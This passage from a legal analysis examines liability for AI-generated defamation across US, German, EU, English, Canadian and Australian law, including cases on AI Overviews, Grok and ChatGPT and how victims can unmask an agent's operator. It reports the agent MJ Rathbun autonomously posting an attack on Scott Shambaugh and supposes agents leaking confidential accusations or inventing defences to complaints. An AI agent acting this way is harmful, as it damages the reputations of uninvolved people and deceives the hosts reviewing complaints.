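Immunity also depends on whether the original author appeared to intend the words for the internet. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), a handyman sent an e-mail accusing a lawyer of owning art looted by the Nazis, and the editor of a newsletter about museum security made small changes and put it online. The Ninth Circuit held that these changes didn't make the editor the author of the e-mail. But he would be immune only if a reasonable person in his position would have thought that the handyman had sent it for publication online. Agents often have access to their operators' private messages, and an operator whose agent posted an accusation from a confidential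 e-mail would have trouble meeting this test.

Combining sources is riskier for an operator than copying them. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man complained that a Google search for his name displayed the words "indecency with a child" beside it, though he had no connection with any such crime. The source listed two unrelated court cases next to each other, and Google's extract ran from one into the other, with dots between them. The Sixth Circuit held that Google was immune because it had only made minor automatic edits to someone else's text.

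An AI summary can add a defamatory claim that its sources don't make. In Jeffery Battle's case against Microsoft, the sources supplied true facts about two men, and Bing added the defamatory claim that the facts were about one man. Techdirt reports that in the Munich case over AI Overviews, the software also drew connections that appeared in none of the linked pages. A false connection of this kind is more like the deleted "not" in the *Roommates.com* example than like Google's dots.

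The table applies these distinctions to an agent that posts about a charity's treasurer, who has stolen nothing. The outcomes are inferences, since no court has decided such a case.

| What the agent found | What the agent posted | Is the operator immune? |
|---|---|---|
| A blogger's false statement that the treasurer stole from the charity | The blogger's sentence, in quotation marks | Probably, since the blogger provided it |
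| The same statement | A faithful paraphrase | Unsettled: the accusation is the blogger's but the wording is new |
| The same statement | "The treasurer stole $40,000", a figure that appears nowhere | Not for the figure, and perhaps not for the sentence |
| True reports that the treasurer resigned in May and that auditors found money missing in June | "The treasurer resigned after taking the missing money" | Probably not, because neither report made that link |
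| A true statement that the treasurer did not steal | The same statement without "not" | Probably not |

Goldman suggests that *Bouck* supports a line between repeating material verbatim and generating something new. That line would be easy to apply to the first and last three rows, but it is too strict for the second. A person who fairly summarises someone else's accusation adds little to the harm, and the test in *Roommates.com* is contribution to the unlawfulness, not the number of new words. But language models paraphrase by default and sometimes change the meaning, so an operator who wants to rely on the immunity would be wise to have the agent quote its sources exactly.

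Oddly, an operator whose agent copies libels without checking them may therefore be immune, while a more careful operator whose agent compares several sources and draws one wrong conclusion may not be.

### Bills to repeal Section 230 or exclude AI from it

Congress had enacted none of the proposals to change this by early December 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), which Senator Lindsey Graham introduced with nine colleagues from both parties on 17 December 2025, would repeal the section entirely. The repeal would take effect two years after enactment, according to *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025), from Senator Dick Durbin's office. PolicyRisk's tracking page, *Sunset Section 230 Act*, still listed the bill only as introduced at the end of August 2026.

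Representative Harriet Hageman's House bill would end the section even sooner, on 31 December 2026. She presented it as a way to force Congress to write something better. In July 2026, Free Speech Coalition's *Sunset To Reform Section 230 Act* listed no action on the bill since its introduction in December 2025.

Other proposals target AI. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act in 2023 (Benton Institute, *Sens. Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*), but it never became law. A House bill from December 2025 would exclude AI-generated content from the immunity, according to Free Speech Coalition's *Deepfake Liability Act*, but it had not advanced by July. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of a national AI law, released in March 2026, would also end Section 230.

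*Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported on 17 November that Durbin and Hawley hoped to use the annual defence bill to pass a measure that would let victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms more easily. The measure wouldn't help someone defamed by an agent. Durbin retires in January, when any of these bills that haven't passed will lapse along with the AI LEAD Act.

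Full repeal of Section 230 would matter most to hosts, because developers and operators probably have no immunity for text that their software invents. A host that ignored a credible complaint about an agent's post could again face liability as a distributor. It would keep some constitutional protection, but in *Section 230*, a Congressional Research Service overview, Brannon and Holmes (2024) expect that protection to be narrower than the current immunity.

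The effect of excluding AI from Section 230 would depend on how the law was written. The 2023 bill covered services that themselves use or provide generative AI, so a site that merely stored an agent's post would have stayed immune. A law that removed immunity for all AI-generated content could also remove it for that site. The site would then have to work out which of its users' posts were AI-generated, and an agent's operator who wanted a post to stay online would have a reason to hide that the agent wrote it.

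## How Europe and other common-law countries assign responsibility

In the United States, a private plaintiff must show carelessness, and a public figure must prove actual malice. Without finding anyone at fault, German courts can order a defendant to stop making a false statement, and courts in England, Canada and Australia can award damages. An operator in these four countries therefore gains much less from saying that nobody read the agent's post. None of their courts appears to have ruled on an independent agent's post yet, but two German rulings on other AI text are closely related.

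### Orders to stop in German law

German courts protect reputation mainly through a constitutional right of personality, which companies and associations also have in a narrower form. If a false statement violates that right, sections 823 and 1004 of the Civil Code let the victim demand that the *Störer*, or "disturber", stop making it. The victim doesn't have to prove intent or carelessness to make this demand, but damages require fault, as does a fine for breaking the court's order.

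Liability depends heavily on whether the defendant made the statement or only helped spread it. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that courts treat a conventional search engine as an indirect disturber, liable only after someone has notified it of a manifest infringement. A direct disturber is responsible for its own statement and can't rely on that rule.

### Google's invented scam claims in Munich

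On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich ruled that Google was a direct disturber for its AI Overviews. The claimants were a publishing house, which runs the online shop Verlagshaus24, and its subsidiary, which publishes books and magazines. According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), Google's autocomplete suggested adding the word "Betrugsmasche" (scam) to the shop's name. Searches on 20 and 26 January 2026 then produced overviews that began with "Yes".

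Between them, the overviews accused the publishers of luring customers into subscription traps, billing people for phone calls that never happened, and changing names to avoid being traced. They also linked the publishers to dubious companies they had no connection to. The first source cited was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publishers.

The publishers' lawyers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and pointed them to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews warned users not to confuse the publishers with one of the dubious companies.

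Google argued that it only displayed other people's information automatically. The court disagreed because the overviews answered the user's question in their own words, arranged the answer under their own headings and ended with advice. Above all, they made claims that none of the linked pages contained. Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google could influence its algorithms, so the court held that the overviews were Google's own statements.

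Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, had held in two earlier decisions that search engines weren't liable for search results or autocomplete suggestions until someone complained. The Munich court gave several reasons for not extending this protection to AI Overviews. A search engine can't investigate what strangers have written on millions of pages, but Google can compare its own summary with the pages it used. People need search engines to find things online, but they can manage without AI summaries. And if Google weren't responsible for a claim its software had invented, victims might have no effective remedy, because the linked websites had never made the claim.

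Google also said that sensible users know not to trust AI text blindly and can check the links. The court accepted that this might be true but held that a speaker is normally liable for a false statement even if further research would expose it. German courts already apply that principle to newspaper headlines, since many people read only the front page. The judges added that the overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. Judge Durkin took a similar view of Google's links in *Keene*, but only in deciding that the case could continue, whereas the Munich court granted a provisional order. The Munich court found no warning in the overview that the content might be unreliable, so the judgment doesn't settle how much a prominent disclaimer would help.

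The judgment leaves open whether Google must check a statement only after someone has pointed out that it may be unlawful. The court says in paragraph 45 that such a limit might be worth considering, but it didn't have to decide because no one disputed that the publishers had complained. It did reject the idea that such a duty would cover only obvious violations. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, suggests that this may matter more to search companies than whose statement an overview is. That seems plausible, since Google would have to open and read the cited pages whenever it received a specific complaint.

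The open point would matter for agents too, because if the duty to check arises only on notice, an operator whose agent publishes one false article has not breached it before the victim complains. The victim could still get an order if the operator left the article online after the complaint, but would find it harder to recover the cost of that first complaint or damages for the days before it.

The court also refused Google the protection that the EU's Digital Services Act gives to companies that store other people's content, because the overviews were Google's own statements. It held that the EU's AI Act didn't help the publishers, since that law lets people complain to a regulator but leaves private claims to other legislation.

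The judgment may be stricter than American law on opinions. The court classed the claim that the publishers were known for dubious practices as an opinion, which German law protects even if it is harsh or badly argued. But this opinion rested on the invented connection to other companies, and the judges also gave it less weight because an algorithm had produced it and nobody actually held it. An American court would probably protect MJ Rathbun's guess that Scott Shambaugh was insecure. A German court would weigh the guess against his personality right, and might also give it less weight because no human had formed it.

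Google had to prove that the damaging factual claims were true, and reviews by unknown customers weren't enough. The publishers lost on two statements. The claim that they worked with a debt collector wasn't damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google, and the other statement appeared in neither overview. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* notes that Google must pay 80% of the court fees. Each breach of the order could cost it up to €250,000.

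Google removed the overviews but was still subject to the order, because the software might generate the same claims again and Google hadn't signed a binding promise with a penalty attached. On 12 June Google announced that it would appeal, as Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) reported, and described the case as about "specific and narrow" errors. No appeal decision appears to have followed by early December 2026.

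A Berlin court was more sympathetic to Google four days after the Munich judgment. A perfume brand had objected to AI Overviews that mentioned its products and linked to sellers of cheaper "scent twins". According to SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), the court held that users see such texts as a search format and not as Google's own advertising. That was a trademark case, and the overviews largely repeated the search results. The two rulings are therefore compatible, and they suggest that an agent's operator is most at risk of liability when the agent adds something that isn't in its sources.

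### Grok's post about Campact

The German ruling closest to the case of an AI agent publishing posts is about Grok, xAI's chatbot, which has its own account on X. On 6 August 2025 Grok replied publicly to a user with a list of organisations that supposedly depended heavily on state funding. The reply included the claim that Campact, a campaign group, got a high share of its money from the federal government. According to heise online's *LG Hamburg*, private donations finance the group.

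A regional court in Hamburg ordered xAI on 23 September 2025 to stop spreading the claim (LG Hamburg, 2025). The court held that people on X don't discount a statement just because an AI wrote it, and may even give it more weight because Grok describes its answers as based on facts. It also held xAI responsible as the operator of the account, since xAI had at least adopted the statements as its own by presenting them there.

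Under this reasoning, an operator could not count on a bot label to protect it. This approach is also simpler than the Munich reasoning, because displaying the statement on an account that xAI ran was enough. The court didn't need to examine how Grok had put the text together or whether its sources supported it.

The order is weak precedent, though. The court decided without a hearing, and although xAI had a chance to respond, it offered nothing to show that the claim was true. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* describes this as decisive because xAI had the burden of proof. The main proceedings were still pending when heise online wrote about the order, and no later judgment appears to have been published. Grok was also answering a user's question, whereas an agent like MJ Rathbun picks its own subjects. If anything, that difference should count against the agent's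 operator, who has no other user to blame for the post.

### An operator that uses another company's model

Google and xAI had each developed the model they operated, so neither German court had to choose between operator and developer. That question could arise if a hobbyist in Cologne connected a rented American model to a blog and the agent wrote that a local builder had bribed an inspector.

Under the Hamburg reasoning, the hobbyist is responsible because the account is the hobbyist's. The result under the Munich reasoning is a little less clear, because it depends on both who offers the AI to readers and who can influence its algorithms. The hobbyist offers the text to readers, but the developer controls most of how the model works. Still, the hobbyist chose the agent's instructions and can delete the post. A court would be unlikely to let an operator avoid an order because it rented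 the model, even though the model is the most important part of the agent.

A ruling by the appeal court in Hamm on 12 May 2026 supports this. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, had sued the cosmetic treatment company Aesthetify because its website chatbot described the two managing directors as specialists in fields such as aesthetic surgery, although they lacked the training that the title requires. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot was a third party. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains that the court instead treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares the court's rejection of the third-party argument with the Canadian ruling against Air Canada.

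The Hamm court applied unfair competition law, which governs how businesses treat consumers and competitors, so its ruling doesn't directly bind a court in a personality rights case. The ruling also wasn't final. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) notes that the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could give Germany its first national ruling on who is responsible for what a chatbot writes.

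The developer's position is harder to predict. In November 2025 another chamber of the Munich court held OpenAI liable for copyright infringement when ChatGPT reproduced song lyrics. According to the editors' summary of the judgment, LG München I (2025), the company operating the model controls the output, but control can pass to a user who provokes that output, which simple prompts don't do. If a court applied that test to defamation, an operator who demanded a smear would be responsible instead of the developer, but the developer might remain responsible if its model invented a bribery allegation after being told to fix bugs. However, OpenAI also ran the chatbot that displayed the lyrics, and that case was also under appeal.

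A developer that only sells access might instead be an indirect disturber. The Munich judgment on AI Overviews restates the general rule that supporting someone else's act can be enough if the defendant had the legal power to prevent it. A developer that can close the operator's account has that power, but an order against a developer that has published its model's weights would achieve little.

### Platforms that host an agent's post in the EU

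Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a company that stores content for its users isn't liable for it as long as the company has no actual knowledge of illegal content. For damages claims, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it learns of the content, it must act quickly to remove or block it. The DSA doesn't define defamation or create a claim for it, so the victim still needs a basis in national law.

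This is the main difference from Section 230, under which a host can usually ignore a complaint. Article 16 of the DSA requires hosts to let people report illegal content electronically. A report gives the host actual knowledge only if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. Writing "this article is full of lies" probably wouldn't be enough. A victim should identify the exact sentence, give the page's address and attach evidence, such as a court record showing that no conviction exists.

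German law has a procedure for less obvious cases. The Federal Court of Justice held in 2011 that a blog host should forward a specific complaint to the blogger. If the blogger doesn't answer in time, the host has to delete the post. If the blogger gives a substantial answer, the complainant has to provide more evidence. The procedure assumes that the reply will come from a person who knows whether the story is true. An agent with access to the account's email could send back a detailed and entirely invented defence within seconds, and the host might then leave the post up.

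Article 6 also doesn't stop a court from ordering a host to end or prevent a violation. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that such an order can cover later posts with identical or equivalent content, provided the host can find the equivalent ones without making its own judgement about each. That might help against an agent that keeps rewriting an accusation, though only while the new versions stay close to the original. A platform can't use Article 6 for an account acting under the platform's authority or control, so X would have trouble invoking it for posts by an agent that X ran.

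In December 2025, in *X v Russmedia Digital*, the Court of Justice opened another way to sue hosts. Someone had used an ad on a Romanian classifieds site to falsely present a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and phone number. Russmedia, which ran the site, removed the ad less than an hour after she complained, but other websites had already copied it. The hosting rule would normally have protected the company because it removed the ad so quickly.

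The Court held that the hosting rule didn't apply to breaches of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It regarded Russmedia as a controller, meaning someone who decides why and how to use personal data, partly because its terms let it exploit users' advertisements for its own commercial purposes. The site therefore had to check whether an advertisement contained sensitive data before publishing it. If it did, the site also had to verify that the advertiser was the person described or had that person's explicit consent, or that another GDPR exception applied. Claims about someone's sex life count as sensitive data even if they are false.

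Taken literally, this would heavily burden any site where agents post. A host can't easily tell whether an account belongs to a person, let alone whether the subject of a post consented to it. But *Russmedia* was about a marketplace for advertisements, and it isn't clear how far it extends to social networks or a code-hosting site such as GitHub. The sensitive categories include health, sex life, religion and political opinions. Accusations of crime fall under a separate article of the GDPR that the ruling didn't address. *Russmedia* is therefore much more likely to cover an agent's false claim that someone has HIV than a false claim that someone took a bribe.

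### Data protection claims against developers and operators

The GDPR also requires controllers to keep personal data accurate, which gives people a possible claim against the developer. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The crimes and the sentence were made up, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children.

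noyb argued in its complaint that OpenAI had breached the accuracy rule and that a small notice about possible mistakes didn't excuse the breach. It asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the defamatory output and adjust the model. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer gave the same answer about Holmen, but noyb objected that the false information might still be inside the model.

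This approach avoids some problems with defamation claims because it doesn't depend on whether a reader believed the answer or whose speech it was, and the regulator can investigate at its own expense. But it is untested, because a language model doesn't store a file about Holmen that someone can correct. OpenAI could argue that the relevant data are the words it displays, and that it met its duty by changing those. The GDPR also protects only people, so the Munich court held that the publishers couldn't rely on it.

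The operator is the clearest controller for an agent's post, because the operator decides that the agent should collect and publish information about people. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, but that exemption doesn't cover a public blog. The Court of Justice decided this in *Lindqvist* (2003), a case about a Swedish church volunteer who had put details of her colleagues on a website. An operator might have a stronger claim to the exemptions for journalism, which the Court interprets broadly. These protect the disclosure of information and ideas to the public, but they would be awkward to claim for an article that no human had read, checked or decided to publish.

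A victim can claim compensation from a controller under Article 82 of the GDPR, including for distress. The Court of Justice has held that the claimant must prove harm, but that the harm doesn't have to reach any minimum level of seriousness. The controller avoids liability if it proves that it wasn't in any way responsible for the event that caused the harm. Under American law, Shambaugh would instead have to show what the operator did wrong.

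### What EU product liability law leaves out

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and the manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it wasn't at fault. The directive compensates people for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data that they don't use for professional purposes. It doesn't cover pure economic loss or damage to reputation, so a defamed person couldn't claim for either under the directive, even if an agent that posts accusations without any check counted as defective.

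The directive doesn't compensate a consultant who loses three clients and many nights' sleep because of an agent's false claim. If the consultant develops clinical depression, the directive may cover that, but a claim for the lost clients would probably still need another legal basis. A defendant would also cite *Krone-Verlag* (2021), in which the Court of Justice interpreted the previous directive. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The Court held that wrong advice in a newspaper doesn't make the newspaper a defective product. Faulty software is different from a faulty article, but the harm from an agent's false claim also comes from what the text says.

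The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which would protect many volunteers who contribute to agent frameworks. A company that builds such a framework into a product it sells can still be liable for the product.

The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people bring fault-based claims. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's breach of duty had caused the AI's output. The presumption could have helped a victim who knew that a developer had skipped a required safeguard but couldn't show how this led to a particular sentence. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Apart from data protection,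 claims for reputational harm therefore still depend mostly on each country's own law.

### England and Wales

English law has long held people liable for libels they didn't intend. In 1908 a newspaper printed a humorous sketch about a churchwarden called Artemus Jones who was enjoying himself in Dieppe with a woman who wasn't his wife. The paper said it had made him up, but a barrister had that name, and his acquaintances thought the sketch was about him. The barrister won £1,750, and the House of Lords upheld the award in *Hulton v Jones* (1910) on the basis of what reasonable readers would understand.

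In *Newstead v London Express* (1940), a newspaper had accurately reported the bigamy conviction of a Harold Newstead from Camberwell. The Court of Appeal held that the report could defame another Harold Newstead who lived in the same district. These cases resemble two common errors by language models, inventing a story and confusing people with the same name. An operator who said that the model had made an honest mistake would be in much the same position as those newspapers.

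Section 1 of the Defamation Act 2013 makes it harder to sue. A statement isn't defamatory unless it has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation. For a business, that means serious financial loss. In *Lachaux v Independent Print* (2019), the UK Supreme Court held that judges must look at the statement's actual effect, not just how bad the words sound. Mark Walters would almost certainly have lost on this ground, because the only person known to have read ChatGPT's claims about him didn't believe them. Wolf River Electric's cancelled contracts would be strong evidence of serious financial loss. Shambaugh's case would be difficult, since many readers took his side and most of the article was opinion.

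Once a claimant shows serious harm, the defendant must prove that the statement was true or that another defence applies. Section 4 protects a statement on a matter of public interest if the defendant reasonably believed that publishing it was in the public interest. An operator who didn't know the article existed had no such belief. An operator who skips review would therefore probably lose this defence in England, although skipping review can help an American operator against a public figure.

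Section 5 protects a website that didn't post the statement itself. The defence fails if the claimant can't identify the poster well enough to sue and the website doesn't follow the required procedure after receiving a proper notice of complaint. The website normally has 48 hours to pass the complaint on to the poster, who then has a few days to respond. If the website can't contact the poster, it must remove the statement within 48 hours of the notice to keep the defence. For an article like the one by MJ Rathbun, an agent with an anonymous operator, this procedure could get the text removed within days but wouldn't get the claimant any money.

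A developer or framework supplier would probably rely on section 10, which lets a court hear a defamation claim against someone other than the statement's author, editor or publisher only if suing one of those three isn't reasonably practicable. The law defines the author as the "originator" of the statement, but excludes anyone who didn't intend it to be published at all. A developer could argue that it never intended to publish anything about the claimant, and the claimant could reply that the model produced every word.

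A developer that isn't an author would be shielded from the claim if the claimant could find the operator, such as a named operator in Leeds, but might not be if the operator had disappeared. The claimant would still have to show that the developer took part in publishing the statement, which is doubtful for a company that only returned text to someone else's software. If the defendant is foreign, section 9 also requires the court to be satisfied that England and Wales is clearly the most appropriate place to sue. An American developer would contest that if most readers were in the United States.

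### Canada

Canadian lawyers have started to discuss agents directly. In *When AI Speaks for Itself*, Reingold, Danaher and Burns (2026) begin with the attack on Shambaugh and ask who would be liable for something similar in Canada. A claimant there has to show that the words were defamatory, referred to the claimant and reached at least one other person, but doesn't have to show that the defendant was careless or meant harm.

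They suggest that an operator might be liable for having "aided, assisted and advised" the AI tool by giving it certain goals or leaving out safeguards. This is a slightly odd description, because someone can only assist a publication that somebody else makes, and they accept that an agent isn't a legal person. It would be simpler to say that the operator published the article using software. They reach a similar result for companies by extending *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, and add that an operator will find it harder to seem passive as the agent gets more freedom.

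Since *Grant v. Torstar* (2009), Canadian law has had a defence of responsible communication on matters of public interest. The publisher has to show that it tried diligently to verify the allegation, given the allegation's seriousness, the urgency of the matter and the reliability of the source. An operator with no verification step would have little evidence of diligence. Its argument would be better if the agent had to find two independent documents before naming anyone, though courts haven't considered whether software can do the verifying.

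*MacIsaac v. Google* is the case to watch. In December 2025 a First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after a Google AI Overview falsely described him as a convicted sex offender, apparently by confusing him with another man. The First Nation later apologised, and MacIsaac sued Google. If he can prove these facts at trial, he'll have an identifiable reader who believed the claim and acted on it, which Walters lacked. He also won't have to show what anyone at Google knew. The court would have to decide whether Google published the summary or merely pointed to other people's pages. The Supreme Court of Canada held in *Crookes v. Newton* (2011) that a simple hyperlink doesn't publish what it links to, but a summary that makes a new accusation is very different from a link.

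Canada has no general equivalent of Section 230. In *Weaver v. Corcoran* (2015), a British Columbia judge held that a newspaper was not the publisher of readers' comments on its website before it knew about them. The newspaper had removed the comments promptly once it knew. A host that ignored a credible complaint about an agent's post would be more likely to be liable. Quebec's civil law does require fault, but in 2023 a Quebec court still ordered Google to pay a man C$500,000 because, despite his complaints, it had kept linking to a page that falsely called him a convicted child abuser.

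### Australia

Australia has also held people liable without fault. In *Lee v Wilson & Mackinnon* (1934), a newspaper reported bribery allegations against a "Detective Lee" in Melbourne. The report gave the wrong rank for the officer concerned, and two other policemen who were Detective Lees could sue. An agent that gets someone's job title slightly wrong could similarly expose its operator to claims from other people who fit the description.

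Australia's High Court took a very broad view of publication in *Fairfax Media v Voller* (2021). Several media companies had posted news stories on their Facebook pages about Dylan Voller, a former youth detainee, and readers had added comments accusing him of serious crimes. The companies argued that they hadn't known about the comments. The court held that they were still publishers because they had facilitated and encouraged the comments by creating the pages and posting the stories. On that reasoning, an operator who sets up a blog and tells an agent to write for it is very likely to be a publisher. A framework supplier that encourages people to connect agents to social media is less directly involved, but a claimant could at least use *Voller* to argue that the supplier is a publisher too.

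A year later, in *Google v Defteros* (2022), the High Court held that Google hadn't published a newspaper article merely by linking to it in search results. This resembles the German distinction between listing pages and writing an answer.

Australian states then agreed on new protections for intermediaries, which New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory brought into force in July 2024. A digital intermediary has a defence if it offers an accessible way to complain and takes reasonable steps to block the material within seven days of a valid complaint. The claimant can defeat the defence by proving malice. Unlike the English procedure, the Australian defence doesn't depend on whether the claimant can identify the poster. It covers people who provide or administer an online service but excludes the statement's author, originator or poster. An agent's operator would normally fall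 within that exclusion, so its main protection would be the requirement that the claimant prove serious harm, which most Australian states have had since 2021.

The reforms also exempt search engines from liability for automated results, but only results that identify a web page, for instance by its title, link or an extract. An AI-written summary that adds an accusation doesn't seem to fit that description. No Australian court has yet decided whether a developer publishes its model's output. Brian Hood, a mayor in Victoria, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 but didn't go through with it. ChatGPT had generated a false claim that he went to prison for bribery, when he had reported the bribery.

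### When each party becomes liable

The table applies when an agent has posted a false and seriously damaging factual claim and the operator, developer and host are independent of one another. Most entries are inferences from cases about chatbots, search engines and newspapers.

| Country | Operator | Model developer | Hosting platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Order to stop: no fault needed, though a duty to check may arise only on notice. Damages: if at fault | Unsettled; perhaps after a complaint, if it can still cut off the operator | After a specific complaint that it fails to handle properly |
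| EU data protection law, including Germany (claims by individuals only) | Likely if it published inaccurate personal data, unless it proves it wasn't responsible | Untested for text that an operator's agent posts | Possibly before any complaint, if the post contains sensitive data and *Russmedia* applies |
| England and Wales | No fault needed, unless it proves a defence | Only if it took part in publication, and usually only if nobody can practicably sue the operator | Usually only if the claimant can't identify the operator and the host mishandles a notice |
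| Canada (outside Quebec) | No fault needed, unless it proves a defence | Untested; the risk is greater if it controls the agent's goals and safeguards | Probably once it knows about the post and doesn't remove it |
| Australia | No fault needed, unless it proves a defence | Untested; *Voller* gives claimants an argument | Where the 2024 reforms apply, if it has no complaints system or doesn't act within seven days |

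## Finding the operator and obtaining a remedy

Unlike the plaintiff in an ordinary defamation case, the victim of an agent's post may not know whom to sue, because the post may show only an account name. The victim has limited time to find the person behind the account. California and New York, for example, allow one year to sue. For a public post, that year normally starts when the post appears, even if the victim hasn't seen it. Scott Shambaugh read the article about him promptly because the agent MJ Rathbun posted the link in reply to him. Someone who first hears of a similar article from an employer fourteen months after it appears may be too late to sue.

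### Suing an account name

American courts let a plaintiff sue a "John Doe" and then use subpoenas, orders to hand over evidence, to get the defendant's name from companies that dealt with them. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Doe v. Cahill* (2005) describes a typical search. An anonymous writer on a local newspaper's blog had called town councilman Patrick Cahill paranoid and mentioned "an obvious mental deterioration". The blog's owner gave Cahill the writer's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. The address belonged to Comcast, so Cahill got a court order requiring Comcast to name the subscriber. Comcast notified the subscriber, who objected.

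Shambaugh told Weiss that he would have to take a similar route, subpoenaing GitHub for the operator's email address, then subpoenaing Google, and then following whatever that turned up (Weiss, 2026, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*).

An IP address may lead only to a household. In Doe v. Cahill, the anonymous writer won on appeal and Comcast didn't have to disclose the name, but according to the Digital Media Law Project, Cahill later traced the address to a computer in the mayor's house. The mayor said his stepdaughter had written the comments. With an agent, the plaintiff also has to show who in the house was running it.

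Filing against John Doe doesn't always stop the limitations period from running. Federal courts often refuse to treat a defendant named after that period ends as if the original complaint had named them.

### What a court requires before it unmasks anyone

The US Constitution protects anonymous speech, so many courts examine the claim before they enforce a subpoena for a speaker's name. The leading test comes from *Dendrite International v. Doe No. 3* (2001), a New Jersey Appellate Division case about comments on a Yahoo message board that accused Dendrite, a software company, of changing its accounting to improve its earnings. The plaintiff must try to notify the poster, including by a message on the same board, and allow time for a reply. The plaintiff must also quote the exact statements and produce some evidence for every element of the claim. The court then weighs the strength of that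 evidence, and the need for the name, against the poster's right to anonymity. Dendrite failed to get the name because it hadn't shown that the comments harmed it.

In *Cahill*, the Delaware court kept the notice and evidence requirements but dropped the separate weighing. It worried that plaintiffs with weak cases would sue just to learn a critic's name and then take revenge outside court. But it didn't require a public figure to produce evidence of actual malice at this stage, because nobody can prove what an unknown person was thinking. The same reasoning should excuse a private plaintiff from proving how carelessly an unknown operator configured an agent, though the court didn't decide that.

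Rules in other states vary. Maryland Courts describe a ruling in which the court endorsed the *Dendrite* steps and refused to identify several forum users because the plaintiff had sued the wrong ones. Skadden's *Trends In Protection Of Anonymous Online* (2018) reports that a Michigan appeals court first declined to adopt either test and a year later adopted only the notice requirement.

Shambaugh would probably fail at this step. He told Weiss in an interview that he didn't think the article was libelous, because the untrue parts weren't seriously damaging. A victim falsely accused of taking bribes would do much better. That victim could swear that the accusation was false, print out the page and call a witness who had read it.

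*Cahill* could still cause trouble for plaintiffs, because an operator's lawyer would quote the court's statement that blogs are by nature not a source of facts on which a reasonable person would rely. That generalisation was doubtful in 2005 and is more doubtful now.

### When the operator says that nobody spoke

Both tests exist because people may keep quiet if they fear being identified. An operator who neither wrote nor read an article can hardly claim that this fear would have changed the wording, so a plaintiff could argue that there is no anonymous speaker to protect.

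New Jersey's courts have relaxed *Dendrite* before. Crowell & Moring's *Four Health Care Company v. John Doe Cases* describes hackers who broke into a hospital's email server and sent the whole hospital messages comparing some employees to Hitler. The appeal court wouldn't let the hackers rely on a strict application of the test. It compared their conduct to breaking in and spray-painting the walls, according to Inside Global Tech's *First Amendment Does Not Protect Hackers' Identities, NJ Court Holds* (2013). But the decision depended on the break-in, and there is no break-in when an agent posts from its own account.

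Dropping the tests also poses a practical problem, because nobody has established whether a human wrote the post when the judge rules on the subpoena. Shambaugh put the chance that a person directed or wrote the article about him at one in four. If a plaintiff could avoid *Dendrite* by alleging that a machine wrote a post, a company could allege the same thing to unmask a human critic who had used a chatbot to tidy up the prose.

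Keeping the notice and evidence requirements seems better, since a plaintiff with a serious claim can usually meet them. A court that also weighs both sides' interests could give the operator's anonymity less weight if the operator insists that no human chose the words.

The notice requirement needs adjusting. A message on the agent's blog may reach only the agent, which might answer it without telling anyone. A court could also require the platform to forward the notice to the account's email address.

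### The records that link an agent to a person

An agent usually depends on several services, and each may have a record of the agent's operator. The table lists the most useful services. An API is the connection the agent's software uses to send requests to a company's model.

| Record | Who holds it | What it could show | Why it might not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-up email and login addresses | Hosting platform, email provider | The connection or account behind the agent | Disposable email address, or software that hides the IP address |
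| Payment details | Model provider, server rental company | A billing name | Prepaid card, free service or the operator's own computer |
| API logs | Model provider | Which customer's agent generated the text, and when | The provider has deleted them, or the victim doesn't know which provider to ask |
| Instructions, memory files and action log | Operator | Who asked for what, and whether anyone read the draft | The operator has deleted them |

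If the agent used a commercial model, the victim could give the provider the post's exact text and time and ask it to search its logs. The provider might object that the search would be too burdensome. MJ Rathbun's operator says they switched between several providers, so the victim might need to subpoena several companies to find the one whose model wrote the post.

Identifying the operator may be easier than seeing the prompts. The federal Stored Communications Act generally stops email and cloud companies from giving private litigants the contents of customers' messages, but allows them to disclose basic account details. How far the Act covers prompts sent to a language model is unsettled. The victim would probably have to identify the operator first, then get the prompts from the operator.

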